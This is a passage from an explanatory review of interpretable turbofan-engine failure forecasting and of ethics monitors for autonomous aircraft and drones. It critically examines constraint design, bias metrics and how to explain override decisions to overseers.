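The tree structure keeps the number of rules down to 411. A single set of rules covering every combination of low, medium and high for 13 sensors would need $3^{13}$, or about 1.6 million. The tree has 333 adjustable parameters, of which 270 belong to the health rules.

### Following one alert

In one rule that Henry and colleagues print, the high-pressure compressor's efficiency estimate is −0.00186 if T30 is high, P15 is low and P40 is medium. According to Cohen, Huan and Ni's *Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines* (2023), T30 is the temperature of the air leaving this compressor, P15 is the pressure in the duct that carries air around the engine's core, and P40 is the pressure at the burner outlet. The rule makes some physical sense, because a less efficient compressor heats the air more for the same rise in pressure.

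Suppose that on one flight T30 is 80% high and 20% medium, P15 is half low and half medium, and P40 is entirely medium. The rule's weight is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.4, so it contributes −0.00074 to the estimate. Three other rules share the remaining weight of 0.6. An engineer who doubts this estimate therefore has to check only four of the 411 rules, which is within the limit of about seven things that Rudin notes people can handle at once.

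The next step compares the estimate with those of worn engines in the training data. An estimate in the worst tenth counts as "failed" and gets a damage score of 1, one at the median gets 0.5, and one in the mildest tenth gets 0. The score ranks the estimate among those engines, so 0.5 doesn't mean that half the compressor has worn away. The printed rule for this level gives the compressor a score of 1 if either its efficiency or its flow has failed.

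If the compressor wears until its score reaches 1, the high-pressure shaft's score also becomes 1, and the forecast drops to zero flights. The printed rule for the last level likewise sets remaining life to zero if the low-pressure shaft has failed. Before either shaft fails, learned rules give intermediate forecasts, and they are designed so that more estimated damage never lengthens the forecast.

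An engineer can read the same chain backwards, from zero flights to the failed shaft, the failed compressor, the low efficiency estimate and the three readings. "High" describes the temperature after correction and smoothing, so the raw reading on a cockpit gauge may look normal.

### Why the health layer is frozen

Henry and colleagues train the model in stages. They first fit the health rules to the simulator's own record of each component's condition, and then freeze them. The conversion from health to damage is also fixed. Only then does a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, adjust the last 63 numbers to forecast remaining life. If $L_{\text{RUL}}$ is the forecast error and $\phi$ stands for the health rules and the damage thresholds, the arrangement amounts to

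$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{RUL}}}{\partial \phi} = 0.$$

Training on remaining life can't change how the model estimates health. Otherwise, training would favor any change to a health estimate that improved the forecast, even one that made the estimate wrong about the component. An estimate labelled "compressor efficiency" could end up measuring general engine wear under the same label.

This has happened in a related kind of model, described in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Forest, Rombach and Fink, 2024). These neural networks first estimate which components have degraded, then compute remaining life from those estimates. The estimates are called "concepts", and the network has to pass its information through them. In one test, the researchers gave a network a single concept, fan degradation, and ran it on an engine whose only fault was in the low-pressure turbine.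 The fan score should have stayed at zero, but it rose steadily to 0.5 as the engine wore out. The network was using the score to encode remaining life, so an engineer who trusted the label would have inspected a healthy fan.

Researchers call this leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that people can no longer interpret a leaking score as the probability that the concept is present. Forest and colleagues had trained the concepts and the forecast together. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites evidence that joint training causes significant leakage even when researchers explicitly decorrelate the concepts. Training the concept layer first reduces leakage, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025). The fuzzy tree is trained in this order.

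Freezing ensures that forecast training doesn't alter the health estimates, but those estimates may already have been wrong. The model has to estimate ten health parameters from fewer than ten independent engine measurements, so different faults can produce nearly the same readings. The rules were also trained on health values from a simulator, and simulated data can't show whether their estimates would track the condition of a real compressor.

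### What readability costs in accuracy

The tree's typical error was 8.44 flights on the 10 test engines in which all five components wear out, and 11.51 flights across all 39 test engines, which cover every type of fault in the data.

The closest comparison is a neural network that Cohen and colleagues trained on N-CMAPSS. It has 10,631 adjustable numbers and a typical error of 8.20 flights, about 3.3 flights less than the tree's error across all fault types. The comparison is unfair in both directions. Cohen and colleagues gave their network the number of flights each engine had already made, which is a strong clue when most engines fail after 60 to 100 flights. Henry and colleagues withheld that number so that their model would have to detect wear. But they also capped remaining life, counting any engine with more life left than the cap as being at the cap, which lowers the measured error.

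The choice of cap can greatly change the measured error. In *CruiseBench*, Cheng and Miao (2026) tested neural networks on cruise data from the same nine N-CMAPSS files. On engines with fan faults, their best network had an error of 6.90 flights when the cap was 52 flights and 4.72 when it was 43. Its average error over all nine files was 3.46 flights, but we can't compare that directly with the tree's 11.51 because they trained and tested on each file separately, used tight caps, and reported the training round that did best on the test engines.

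More parameters don't always bring more accuracy. Henry and colleagues list a network with about a million parameters and an error of 12.5 flights. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2021), in *A stacked deep convolutional neural network to predict the remaining useful life*, reached an error of 6.24 with about four million parameters, though they prepared the data differently.

Henry and colleagues also measured part of the accuracy lost by keeping the model readable. They replaced the fixed conversion from health to damage with one that training could adjust to improve the forecast. On engines with faults in all five components, this cut the average error by about 1.3 flights, from 8.07 to 6.78. In an engine-by-engine comparison on the 11 held-out engines common to both versions, the average difference was 2.14 flights, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.34. The fixed conversion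 therefore probably does reduce accuracy, although the size of the reduction is uncertain. Readability may reduce accuracy in other ways that this comparison could not measure, because both versions used the frozen health rules and reduced each flight to 13 averages.

Forest and colleagues compared readable and opaque networks more cleanly, using the same data and a similar first stage for all of them. They tested 16 engines, each with a fault in one component.

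| Network | What passes through the bottleneck | Typical error (flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No named concepts | 6.79 |
| Yes/no bottleneck | "Degraded" or "not degraded" for each component | 12.50 |
| Graded bottleneck | A score from 0 to 1 for each component | 8.08 |
| Concept embeddings | 16 numbers for each component | 6.15 |

The concept embeddings are harder to interpret than the table suggests. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they may be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks because they tend to leak more information. Forest and colleagues found that the embeddings can store information about remaining life in the numbers that represent a component as healthy. The network may then correctly report that the fan is healthy while using the fan's 16 numbers to forecast when the turbine will fail.

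An expert can correct named concepts. If an inspection confirms that a turbine has degraded, for example, the engineer can set that concept's score to 1 and get a new forecast. In simulated inspections, such corrections reduced the embedding network's error from 6.15 to 5.96 flights but raised the errors of the two plain bottlenecks to 13.59 and 10.87.

On this evidence, Rudin's claim that models can be readable without losing accuracy doesn't hold for engine forecasts, at least with the designs tried so far. How much the lost accuracy matters depends on the decision. Two extra flights of error would hardly affect a repair planned two months ahead but would matter a lot for an engine with five flights left.

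### Fan faults and other blind spots

To see how the tree handles unfamiliar faults, Henry and colleagues left each of the nine files out of training in turn and tested the model on it. The error was roughly 10 to 13 flights for eight of the files and 19.59 flights for the other, which covered engines in which only the fan was failing.

An overseer watching such an engine would see its damage score rise part of the way and then level off, while the forecast stayed close to its maximum as the engine approached failure. Henry and colleagues argue that the model's failure is legible, because an opaque model could give the same forecast with no sign that it had missed the fault. That helps an investigator who already knows how the engine failed, but an engineer who doesn't might take the level damage score as a good sign. The rule that sets remaining life to zero doesn't help either, because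 the estimated damage never gets high enough to trigger it.

The researchers had reason to expect this failure. For each of the ten health parameters, they had tried all 286 groups of three sensors. An acceptable group had to follow the component's true condition and react much less to wear on the other shaft. For high-pressure compressor efficiency, for example, wear on the other shaft moved the best estimate only about a quarter as much as wear in the compressor.

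| Component | Shaft | Can the cruise averages diagnose it? |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure compressor | High-pressure | Yes, both efficiency and flow |
| High-pressure turbine | High-pressure | Marginally |
| Low-pressure turbine | Low-pressure | Efficiency yes, flow marginally |
| Low-pressure compressor | Low-pressure | No |
| Fan | Low-pressure | No |

"Marginally" means that the result passed the threshold by no more than its usual variation between tests. Each result is the best of 286 attempts, so the positive results somewhat overstate performance. The negative results are more reliable because even the best attempt failed.

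Henry and colleagues never tested the high-pressure compressor against the high-pressure turbine, so the table doesn't show that the model can distinguish between two components on the same shaft. If the alert in the earlier example named the compressor, a mechanic would have good reason to open the engine's core but shouldn't rule out the turbine.

Fan wear may go undetected because the engine's controller holds fan speed steady during cruise, so the wear shows up as changes in fuel flow and temperature, which other faults also cause. Henry and colleagues suggest this explanation but haven't tested it. Data from other parts of the flight may help. Forest and colleagues' embedding network, which used complete flights, was right 95% of the time about whether the fan had degraded. However, always answering "no" would also have been right most of the time, because only one of the four files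 contained fan faults.

Even with data from full flights, Forest and colleagues' networks usually reported only the turbine in worse condition when both were wearing out. A mechanic who replaced that turbine could return the engine to service with the other still failing.

### Limits of the fuzzy tree

Every engine in the data flies until it fails, and each has at least one failing component. Airlines repair or remove most engines long before they fail, so real fleets provide few complete histories. The rule that a fully damaged component means zero remaining life also assumes that damage always progresses to failure. Henry and colleagues say this rule would need reworking wherever repairs can stop or reverse the damage.

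When preparing the data, the researchers correct for operating conditions using the first fifth of each engine's life. Nobody would know how long that is for an engine still in service, because it depends on when the engine fails. The researchers suggest using a fixed number of early flights instead, but they didn't measure how that would change the errors.

The tree also gives a single number with no uncertainty interval, so such a forecast could not have warned the remote pilot in the fuel pump example about the small chance of early failure.

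A certifier might value the tree because its rules are simple enough for formal verification, in which software called a solver checks that a property holds for every possible input. Henry and colleagues identify four properties to prove, including that the forecast stays within its bounds and that more estimated damage never lengthens the forecast, but they did not run a solver. Even proving those two properties would not help with fan faults, because the proof would cover the model's estimate of damage, not the damage itself.

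### Physics-based and hybrid models

The tree learned from health values that a simulator supplied, but such values are rarely available for real engines. Engineers need less of this data if they already know how a part wears out. For example, a physics-based model of a fuel pump might calculate bearing wear from load and speed, and an engineer could check each quantity. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) describes such models as accurate and interpretable, but they require complete knowledge of the system, take a lot of work to build and rarely transfer to other machines.

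Hybrid models combine physical knowledge with learning from data. Engineers can add the physics in three main ways:

- They can put it in the training data, for instance by adding simulated pump failures.
- They can build it into the model's structure, so that the model can't produce a forecast that breaks the rule.
- They can penalise violations during training, which makes them less likely but still possible.

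The fuzzy tree's structure guarantees that a higher damage estimate never lengthens the forecast time to failure. An overseer can rely on this rule even when readings are unfamiliar, whereas a network trained with a penalty for breaking it may still do so.

Braun and colleagues reviewed 212 studies and found that adding physics consistently improved predictions over conventional baselines, but most of the studies concerned lithium-ion batteries and bearings. They write that physics should help to fix poor generalisation, an inability to infer causes and a lack of interpretability, but conclude that some of the claimed improvements lack sufficient evidence. Adding physics doesn't necessarily make a model readable. A neural network trained with a penalty for impossible wear rates is still opaque, so an engineer would need a method such as SHAP to explain its forecasts.

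## What makes a flight decision ethically problematic or biased, and how software detects it

A vehicle can forecast a failure accurately and still respond to it badly. The cargo aircraft with the failing fuel pump turned towards a small airfield, on a route that crosses the edge of a town. People in the town might call that decision unsafe, unfair or biased, and an investigator would need different evidence for each complaint.

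In *Trustworthy Autonomy through Ethics-Aware Integrity Monitoring* (2025), Khan and Yairi proposed adding an ethics monitor to an aircraft's health management. This software checks a proposed action against coded rules on harm, law and fairness, and vetoes the action if it breaks a hard rule. Whether the monitor can catch a problem depends on the kind of problem.

### Five complaints about one diversion

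A flight decision may break the law, for example by taking the aircraft through a temporary no-fly zone around a fire. Software can check this by comparing the route with a map. But legality doesn't determine whether a decision is right. Khan and Yairi describe emergency landings that meet airworthiness standards while consistently putting passengers ahead of people on the ground. Crossing the no-fly zone can also be right if it is the only way to avoid coming down in a street.

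The aircraft may have imposed a disproportionate risk on people outside it. Suppose the direct route spends two minutes over the town, and a detour over farmland would add three minutes to the flight. The pump has a 5% chance of failing within 40 minutes, or 0.125% a minute if the risk is spread evenly. The direct route then carries a 0.25% (1 in 400) chance of a pump failure over the town. The detour removes that risk but adds a 0.375% chance of a failure over fields. Nobody is on board, so the direct route endangers residents mainly to save time and protect the cargo. With passengers, the judgement would be harder because they would bear the extra 0.375% risk.

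The software's objective may omit someone's interests. A planner that scores routes only by time and fuel gives no weight to the safety of a town below. If the fastest routes usually cross farmland, its record will show little sign of the problem. An engineer can test for the omission in a simulator by placing a town under the chosen route and checking whether the planner changes its choice. In one of Khan and Yairi's cases, the planner considers only passenger survival when choosing between landing in a field and in a lake, so danger to bystanders can't affect the result.

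A planner can also give everyone's safety proper weight and still endanger people its software fails to detect. Suppose a drone photographs a field before making an emergency landing there. If its software recognises adults more reliably than children, it is more likely to land where children are playing than where adults are, even though nobody wrote a rule that gives children's safety less weight.

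Finally, the aircraft's behaviour may only be unusual. NASA's eight-rotor drone took a roundabout path to its landing spot. No ordinary survey flight would include such a path, but it was the only option that broke no rules. Unusual behaviour gives an overseer a reason to look more closely, but it isn't evidence that anyone was wronged.

Bias is a pattern across decisions, so a single diversion is rarely enough to prove it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reproduces the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's list of three sources of bias. Systemic bias comes from history and institutions, for instance when planners learn from old routes that kept aircraft away from wealthy districts. Human bias comes from users, such as a dispatcher who questions diversions over one neighbourhood but approves them over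 another. Statistical bias comes from how developers sample data and choose models, as when a camera system learns from photographs, few of which show children.

### Where the 7.5% figure comes from

To illustrate biased perception, Khan and Yairi write that pedestrian detection is up to 7.5% less accurate for darker-skinned people under certain conditions. They cite *Artificial Intelligence risk measurement* (Giudici, Centurelli and Turchetta, 2024), but that paper proposes risk indicators for AI in financial services, such as credit scoring, and its abstract doesn't mention pedestrians.

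The figure does match one that Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reported in the first version of their study. They ran eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs taken from vehicles and compared the miss rates for different groups. If $TP$ is the number of people a detector found and $FN$ the number it missed, then

$$\text{miss rate} = 1 - \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

On average, the detectors missed 38.58% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.05% of light-skinned ones, a gap of about 7.5 percentage points. Describing the gap as "up to" 7.5 points is wrong because that figure is the average over all conditions. At night, the average gap was 9.68 points.

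Two of the eight detectors produced nearly all of the gap. YOLOX missed 8.08% of light-skinned people and 38.78% of dark-skinned people, and RetinaNet missed 10.76% and 38.78%. The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 percentage points, and three of them missed light-skinned people slightly more often. An aircraft developer would learn little from the average across all eight, because the risk depends heavily on the detector the aircraft carries.

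Li and colleagues later revised the study. The revised version includes 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. The average gap between the two groups fell to 0.44 points, and the researchers no longer report a large difference. Khan and Yairi's example relies on the earlier, superseded result.

The evidence of bias against children is much stronger. In the revised version, detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The first version reported almost the same average, with gaps from about 13 to 28 points across the eight detectors. Li and colleagues suggest that size explains much of this, because children take up less of the image and small objects are harder to detect. They also found that detectors missed women more often than men at night. In the first version, the night-time miss rates were about 40% for women and 37% for men, while the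 daytime rates were almost equal.

These numbers may not apply to drones, because Li and colleagues labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. If a drone camera points straight down and spreads 4,000 pixels across 120 metres of ground, each pixel covers three centimetres, so shoulders half a metre wide take up about 17 pixels. At that size, the age gap might shrink because the detector misses more adults too, or grow because children become too small to detect at all. A developer would need to measure miss rates on aerial images, separately for each group and at several heights and light levels.

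An ethics monitor can't make this measurement during a flight, because calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many people the detector missed, and the software on board has no record of them. If the monitor gets its information from the same camera system as the planner, it will approve a landing on a child that the system failed to detect.

### From the ethical governor to hard constraints

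Khan and Yairi take their basic design from a 2009 technical report by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan of Georgia Tech, which proposed an "ethical governor" to constrain lethal action by autonomous systems. Like a mechanical governor, which limits an engine's speed without steering the vehicle, an ethical governor leaves the planning to other software and blocks or flags proposals that break a rule.

In Khan and Yairi's version for aircraft, an action must satisfy three hard constraints:

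$$C_1: G(\neg\,\text{inside}(\text{NFZ})), \qquad C_2: R_{\text{public}} \le R_{\max}, \qquad C_3: P(\text{failure} \mid t) \le \theta.$$

$G$ means "always" and NFZ stands for no-fly zone, so $C_1$ requires the aircraft to stay outside the zone at all times. $C_2$ caps the risk to bystanders, and $C_3$ caps the predicted probability of a failure. The monitor allows an action that meets all three constraints and vetoes any other. The no-fly rule is the easiest to verify, since the other two rely on estimates that may be wrong.

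A route can stay under the cap on public risk and still impose disproportionate risk. Suppose an operator sets $R_{\max}$ at 1 in 200. The cargo aircraft's direct route has a 1 in 400 chance of a failure over the town, so it passes, even though a three-minute detour would avoid the town. To catch this, the monitor would have to compare the proposed route with the alternatives and weigh its extra risk against the time it saves.

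A cap on total risk can also hide how unevenly people share it. The expected number of deaths is the same whether one person faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death or a thousand people each face a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, but many people would object more strongly to the first arrangement. A designer who agrees with them needs a separate limit on the risk to any one person.

The cap on failure probability poses a different problem, because once a pump has deteriorated far enough, every available action may exceed the cap, including an immediate landing. A monitor that applied the cap literally would veto all of them, even though the aeroplane can't delay acting until a better option is proposed.

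Khan and Yairi's algorithm partly avoids this by ordering a return to base when the failure probability reaches the limit and "TTB", apparently the time to base, exceeds the part's remaining useful life. But an aircraft in that situation probably won't reach base, so the cargo aircraft would be right to head for a nearer airfield. A more sensible rule would order the return earlier, while the flight home was still shorter than a cautious estimate of remaining life.

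The no-fly rule can also conflict with Khan and Yairi's own priorities. They rank safety of life above legal compliance, but a hard constraint removes every illegal option before the software ranks the rest. If the only empty field within reach lay inside a no-fly zone, the monitor would rule it out and leave the aircraft to choose among occupied ones. Designers can prevent this by writing an emergency exception into the rule, but only if they anticipate the need for one.

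### Measuring distance from a norm

Khan and Yairi acknowledge that an ethics monitor may miss unethical behaviour that nobody has encoded. Their design therefore includes a deviation score, which measures how far an action is from expected behaviour:

$$D(a_t) = \lVert f(a_t) - f_{\text{norm}} \rVert_2.$$

Here $f(a_t)$ is a list of numbers describing the action at time $t$, such as its path and its distance from risky areas, and $f_{\text{norm}}$ is the corresponding list for normal behaviour. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor reports a "bias anomaly".

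Take a drone that normally lands 400 metres from the nearest houses and descends at 2 metres a second. In an emergency it lands 300 metres from them and descends at 6 metres a second. The two differences are 100 and 4, so the score is

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 4^2} \approx 100.1.$$

The drone came down three times as fast as usual, but this added less than 0.1 to the score. If the designer had measured the distance to the houses in kilometres, the same landing would have scored about 4, almost entirely because of the descent rate. To make the score usable, the designer first has to put the features on a common scale. One way is to divide each difference by that feature's usual variation. If the usual variation is 50 metres for distance and 0.5 metres a second for descent rate, the differences become 2 and 8, and the score is about 8.2.

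Even after scaling, the score doesn't show whether the change was good or bad. A normal descent 500 metres from the houses scores the same as one 300 metres away, because both differ from the 400-metre norm by 100 metres. The monitor would therefore flag the more careful landing as a bias anomaly whenever it flagged the less careful one.

Emergencies make this worse. The norm consists mostly of routine flights, so the score will be highest when a failing part forces the vehicle to do something it rarely does. Loosening the threshold during emergencies would reduce the false alarms but also let more bad decisions through at the most dangerous time. A designer could build a separate norm for emergencies, but would have few real emergencies to build it from.

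The norm itself can be biased. For example, a delivery company might move its routes away from a wealthy district after complaints, so that 90% of its flights cross a poorer one. If the company calculates the norm from these flights, another flight over the poorer district scores close to zero, and the monitor reports a flight over the wealthy district as biased, even though it would spread the flights more evenly. The company could instead base the norm on how its drones ought to fly. That would avoid copying its history, but people would again have to write down what is fair, which the score was supposed to make less necessary.

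For these reasons, "unusual action" would be a more accurate label than "bias anomaly". An auditor could still use the score to select flights for review, as long as they also check some flights with low scores.

### Ten drones near a no-fly zone

Khan and Yairi also measure fairness within a group of drones. They simulate ten drones flying near a temporary no-fly zone, such as one around an emergency site. The software adds up the time $E_j$ that drone $j$ spends within a set distance of the zone and divides it by the total for all the drones:

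$$F_j = \frac{E_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} E_k}.$$

With ten drones, an equal share of the exposure is 0.1 each. In the simulation, drone 6 has a satellite navigation fault that makes its reported position drift. According to the log, health management flagged the drift at time 210, the ethics monitor vetoed a move into the zone at 214, and the drone turned outwards at 215. Khan and Yairi report that drone 6 had a disproportionate share of the exposure and suggest retuning its controller or giving it different tasks.

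Suppose drone 6 spent 120 seconds near the zone and each of the others spent 20. The table compares this with two ways of making the shares equal.

| Situation | Drone 6 | Each other drone | Total | Drone 6's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 120 s | 20 s | 300 s | 0.4 |
| Drone 6 stays further away | 20 s | 20 s | 200 s | 0.1 |
| The others move closer | 120 s | 120 s | 1,200 s | 0.1 |

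Measured by shares alone, moving the other nine drones closer is exactly as fair as repairing the problem, but it raises total exposure to four times its starting level. Software that only tried to equalise the shares could produce either outcome. A monitor should therefore limit the total time near the zone and use the shares only to see how the drones divide it. Shares can also mislead when the total is very small. If one drone spends one second near the zone and the rest spend none, its share is 1, the most unequal result possible.

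Equal shares may not be desirable. Drone 6 is the most likely to misjudge the boundary, so its safest share is zero until someone repairs it.

The larger difficulty is how the software knows that drone 6 is drifting. In the simulation, it compares the reported position $\hat p_j(t)$ with the true position $p_j(t)$ and flags an anomaly if

$$\lVert \hat p_j(t) - p_j(t) \rVert > \varepsilon.$$

A simulator has the drone's true position because it moves the drone, whereas a real drone has only its sensors. The simulation also uses the true position for the veto and the exposure share, so on a real drone an error in the reported position would affect them as well. Suppose the software issues warnings within 50 metres of the zone, and drone 6 reports that it is 60 metres outside when it is really 10 metres inside. Software that relied on the reported position would issue no warning or veto and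 add nothing to the drone's exposure, so drone 6 would appear to be among the fairest in the group even though it had broken the rule.

A real system could compare satellite navigation with an independent estimate, perhaps from motion sensors, a camera or radio distances to the neighbouring drones. A mismatch would reveal an error but not which source to trust, as with the conflicting altitude sensors on NASA's drone. Until the monitor could determine which source was reliable, it could enlarge the no-fly zone by the possible error. If drone 6 might be 70 metres from its estimated position, it should stay at least 70 metres further out.

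Khan and Yairi state that drones hold no moral claims, and describe the measure as "operational equity", meaning a balanced spread of hazards and lost missions across vehicles. It helps an operator find a faulty drone or a badly divided workload, but even a perfect measurement of each vehicle's share doesn't show that a person was treated unfairly.

The same calculation would be more relevant to ethics if it counted flying time over districts instead of drones. A district with 30% of the residents and 60% of the flying time gets twice the average exposure per resident. An operator could still equalise exposure by flying more over the other districts, so the total would matter here too.

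### Whether ethics can belong to a machine

Hobbs and Li, writing for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, object to the idea of an ethical machine. They define ethics, in this context, as the rules that societies and cultures create for the moral and just use of technology. They see ethics as a property of teams of humans and machines, not of machines alone. They argue that attributing ethical behaviour to AI treats it like a person and creates unrealistic expectations. They write that designing an ethical AI may be practically impossible, but that people can design and use AI with ethical use in mind.

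This is plausible because the same surveillance drone, running the same software, can track a wildfire one day and spy on a political meeting the next. It may stay outside every no-fly zone and below every risk limit on both flights. The second flight is wrong because of the purpose of the people who sent the drone, and none of the three hard constraints refers to purpose. Similarly, if a manager had sent out the cargo aircraft knowing that the pump was suspect, the most serious ethical failure would have come before the monitor had any decision to check.

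Hobbs and Li also doubt that designers can foresee every situation. They recall the legend of the Golem of Prague, a clay protector that misinterprets its instructions, and Isaac Asimov's stories in which changing the strength or order of a robot's laws has unintended results. A failure cap that rules out every available landing is a small engineering example of the same problem.

They acknowledge an opposing view, that developers can and should program machine-learning systems with a procedure for ethical decisions. The strongest argument for it is that humans may not have time to intervene. The cargo aircraft's pilot has ten seconds, and controllers on Earth may not learn of a failure near Mars for 22 minutes. In such cases, the priorities already in the software determine what happens. A planner that scores only time and fuel in effect gives the town a value of zero, so leaving out ethical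 rules doesn't make the software neutral.

An example from Hobbs and Li's paper shows how much the two views can share. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Its designers ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's purpose but ranks last, so the system acts only after a pilot would normally have reacted. Hobbs and Li report that it has been credited with saving 13 pilots since 2014.

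People chose those priorities in advance, and the aircraft can apply them whether or not anyone calls it ethical. Hobbs and Li's objection is therefore a good reason to be careful about what coded limits prove, but not to remove them from an autonomous aircraft. A reader could take a log entry of "ethically compliant" to mean that the software had judged the whole decision, when it had only found that the action broke none of its rules. The entry could also draw attention away from the people who wrote the rules and approved the flight.

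The two sides still disagree about cases that no rule covers. Khan and Yairi are exploring ethics monitors that adapt through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Such a monitor might respond to situations its designers had missed, but someone would have to choose the rewards, and an overseer would find it harder to inspect than three fixed constraints.

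### Who sets the rules

Many ethical choices in these systems take the form of numbers. Suppose $R_{\max}$ limits the chance of killing a bystander to 1 in 1,000 for each diversion. An operator whose fleet makes 2,000 diversions a year could stay within the limit every time and still kill two people a year on average. Engineering can't determine whether that expected number of deaths is acceptable.

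Khan and Yairi ask whose ethics the software should encode, noting that countries approach risk differently. They recommend updating the rules regularly and possibly involving ethicists in the design. Hobbs and Li propose that an algorithm for ethical dilemmas should match its users' ethical boundaries, and that developers should poll users where practical. They show that these boundaries vary by citing the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that asked people what a self-driving car should do in various crashes and found that answers differed between social groups.

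Polling users makes sense for a system that mainly affects its users. The users of a cargo aircraft are its operator and its customers, but the people most at risk from a diversion live under the route. A poll of users could therefore leave these people out, just as a badly designed objective does. An aircraft may also cross a border during an emergency. Either its limit on public risk would then have to change in mid-flight, or one country's residents would be subject to another country's judgement of acceptable risk.

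Including everyone under the route would be fairer, but it wouldn't be enough. Most residents might vote to send every diversion over the same small neighbourhood, so the people living there would still need a limit on their own risk that the majority couldn't raise.

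## Explaining a disputed decision to an overseer

An overseer who disputes a decision may want to know which rule it broke, why the software chose it over another option, or what led the planner to propose it. Each question needs a different explanation, and answering the wrong one can mislead the overseer even if every figure in the answer is correct.

| Account | Question it answers | Example |
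|---|---|---|
| The broken rule | Why couldn't the aircraft do that? | The route entered a no-fly zone |
| The rejected alternative | Why the lake and not the field? | The lake was worse for passengers but much safer for bystanders |
| The influential inputs | Why did the planner propose the field? | The short distance raised the field's score most |

In Khan and Yairi's emergency landing case, an electric aircraft has a faulty rotor and a failing battery. The planner chooses a suburban field, where passengers have a 90% chance of survival, over a more distant lake, where they have an 80% chance. About two seconds later, the ethics monitor diverts the aircraft to the lake, which it scores higher than the field. No hard rule decides the choice, so an explanation that cited a broken rule would be wrong.

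When a hard rule does decide the outcome, naming it gives the exact reason. But the rule may be a bad one, or the software may have applied it using a wrong position or an old map. The software also has to record which rule applied, because in Khan and Yairi's procedure a no-fly violation and a threat to life trigger the same override. If a route breaks both rules and the log lists only the no-fly zone, a pilot could get permission to enter the zone and still not know about the threat to life.

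A comparison can mislead by leaving out one side. In the landing case, the log lists "higher survival probability for onboard passengers" as the reason for the field and "minimizing public risk" as the reason for the lake. It omits each site's disadvantage. A fair comparison would state that landing on the lake instead of the field lowers the passengers' chance of survival from 90% to 80% and the chance of harm to the public from about 30% to almost zero. The lake seems careful compared with the field, but it might seem reckless compared with an empty car park that the planner never considered, so overseers need to be able to propose an alternative of their own.

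### A sample override record

Khan and Yairi give a sample record of an override at a no-fly zone. The basic version contains the time, the decision ("override") and the reason ("no-fly zone"). To give the rationale behind the decision, they then add the "top features" from SHAP or LIME: wind speed +0.31, GPS confidence −0.22 and map data +0.18.

The monitor's veto is deterministic: it blocks any route that enters the restricted zone. That rule already explains the veto. We can still compute SHAP scores, but they add nothing. Suppose the output is 1 for a veto and 0 otherwise, and we compare this flight with one that stayed clear of the area on a day with no zone. Changing only the route or adding only the zone doesn't produce a veto, but doing both does, so the route and the zone each score 0.5. Wind speed scores zero because the rule doesn't use it.

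A score of +0.31 for wind must therefore belong to some other output, most plausibly the planner's rating of the route. At most, the three scores explain why the planner proposed a route that the monitor then blocked. Even that explanation is weak, because the record doesn't include the output's name, its units or the reference flights. "GPS confidence −0.22" could mean that poor reception made the route less attractive or that good reception did. The three scores add up to 0.27, but without the scores of the other inputs, nobody can tell whether these three account for most of the result.

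The "Map data" entry is the most interesting because a planner that proposes flying into a closed zone may be using an outdated map. An overseer would need the map's date, which the record omits. Here is a version an overseer could act on, with invented details for a delivery drone.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | At 14:32 the monitor blocked route B. The drone is flying route C. |
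| Rule | No-fly zone 17, active from 13:00 to 18:00 |
| Facts used | Route B enters the zone at 14:34 and passes 140 metres inside its edge. The position error is at most 30 metres. |
| Why the planner proposed B | Its map dates from 11:45. The zone was announced at 12:30. |
| Alternatives | Route C takes 4 minutes longer and leaves 24% battery (minimum 20%). Route D is shorter but exceeds the limit on bystander risk. |
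| What would change the decision | Permission to enter the zone, received before 14:34 |
| What the overseer should do | Nothing in flight. Update the maps of other drones before they take off. |

The remote pilot needs only the decision, the alternatives and the last row. An investigator would want everything. They could check the explanation about the map by rerunning the planner with the newer map. If the planner still proposed route B, the old map was not the whole cause. The attributions could stay in an appendix, as long as the appendix named the output and the reference flights.

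### Agents that choose by ranked reasons

If a planner chooses by explicit reasons, nobody has to reconstruct them later. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a prototype of such a planner for unmanned aircraft. The prototype is a "rational agent", a program that chooses its plans according to its stored beliefs and goals.

In normal flight the agent uses ordinary plans, which are assumed to be ethical. If no plan applies, or the one it tried fails, it asks a separate planner for new ones. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent chooses the least bad. Unlike Arkin's ethical governor, the agent may violate a concern when every alternative is worse, so it can still pick a landing site when none is acceptable.

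In their general ranking, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging other property. Each phase of flight has its own more detailed list, in which a higher number marks a more serious concern. Let $n_k(p)$ be the number of concerns of rank $k$ that plan $p$ would violate. The agent prefers plan $p$ to plan $q$ if

$$n_r(p) < n_r(q), \qquad r = \max\{k : n_k(p) \neq n_k(q)\}.$$

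In words, it finds the most serious rank at which the two plans differ and takes the plan with fewer violations there. Less serious concerns only break ties. In one test the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
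| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

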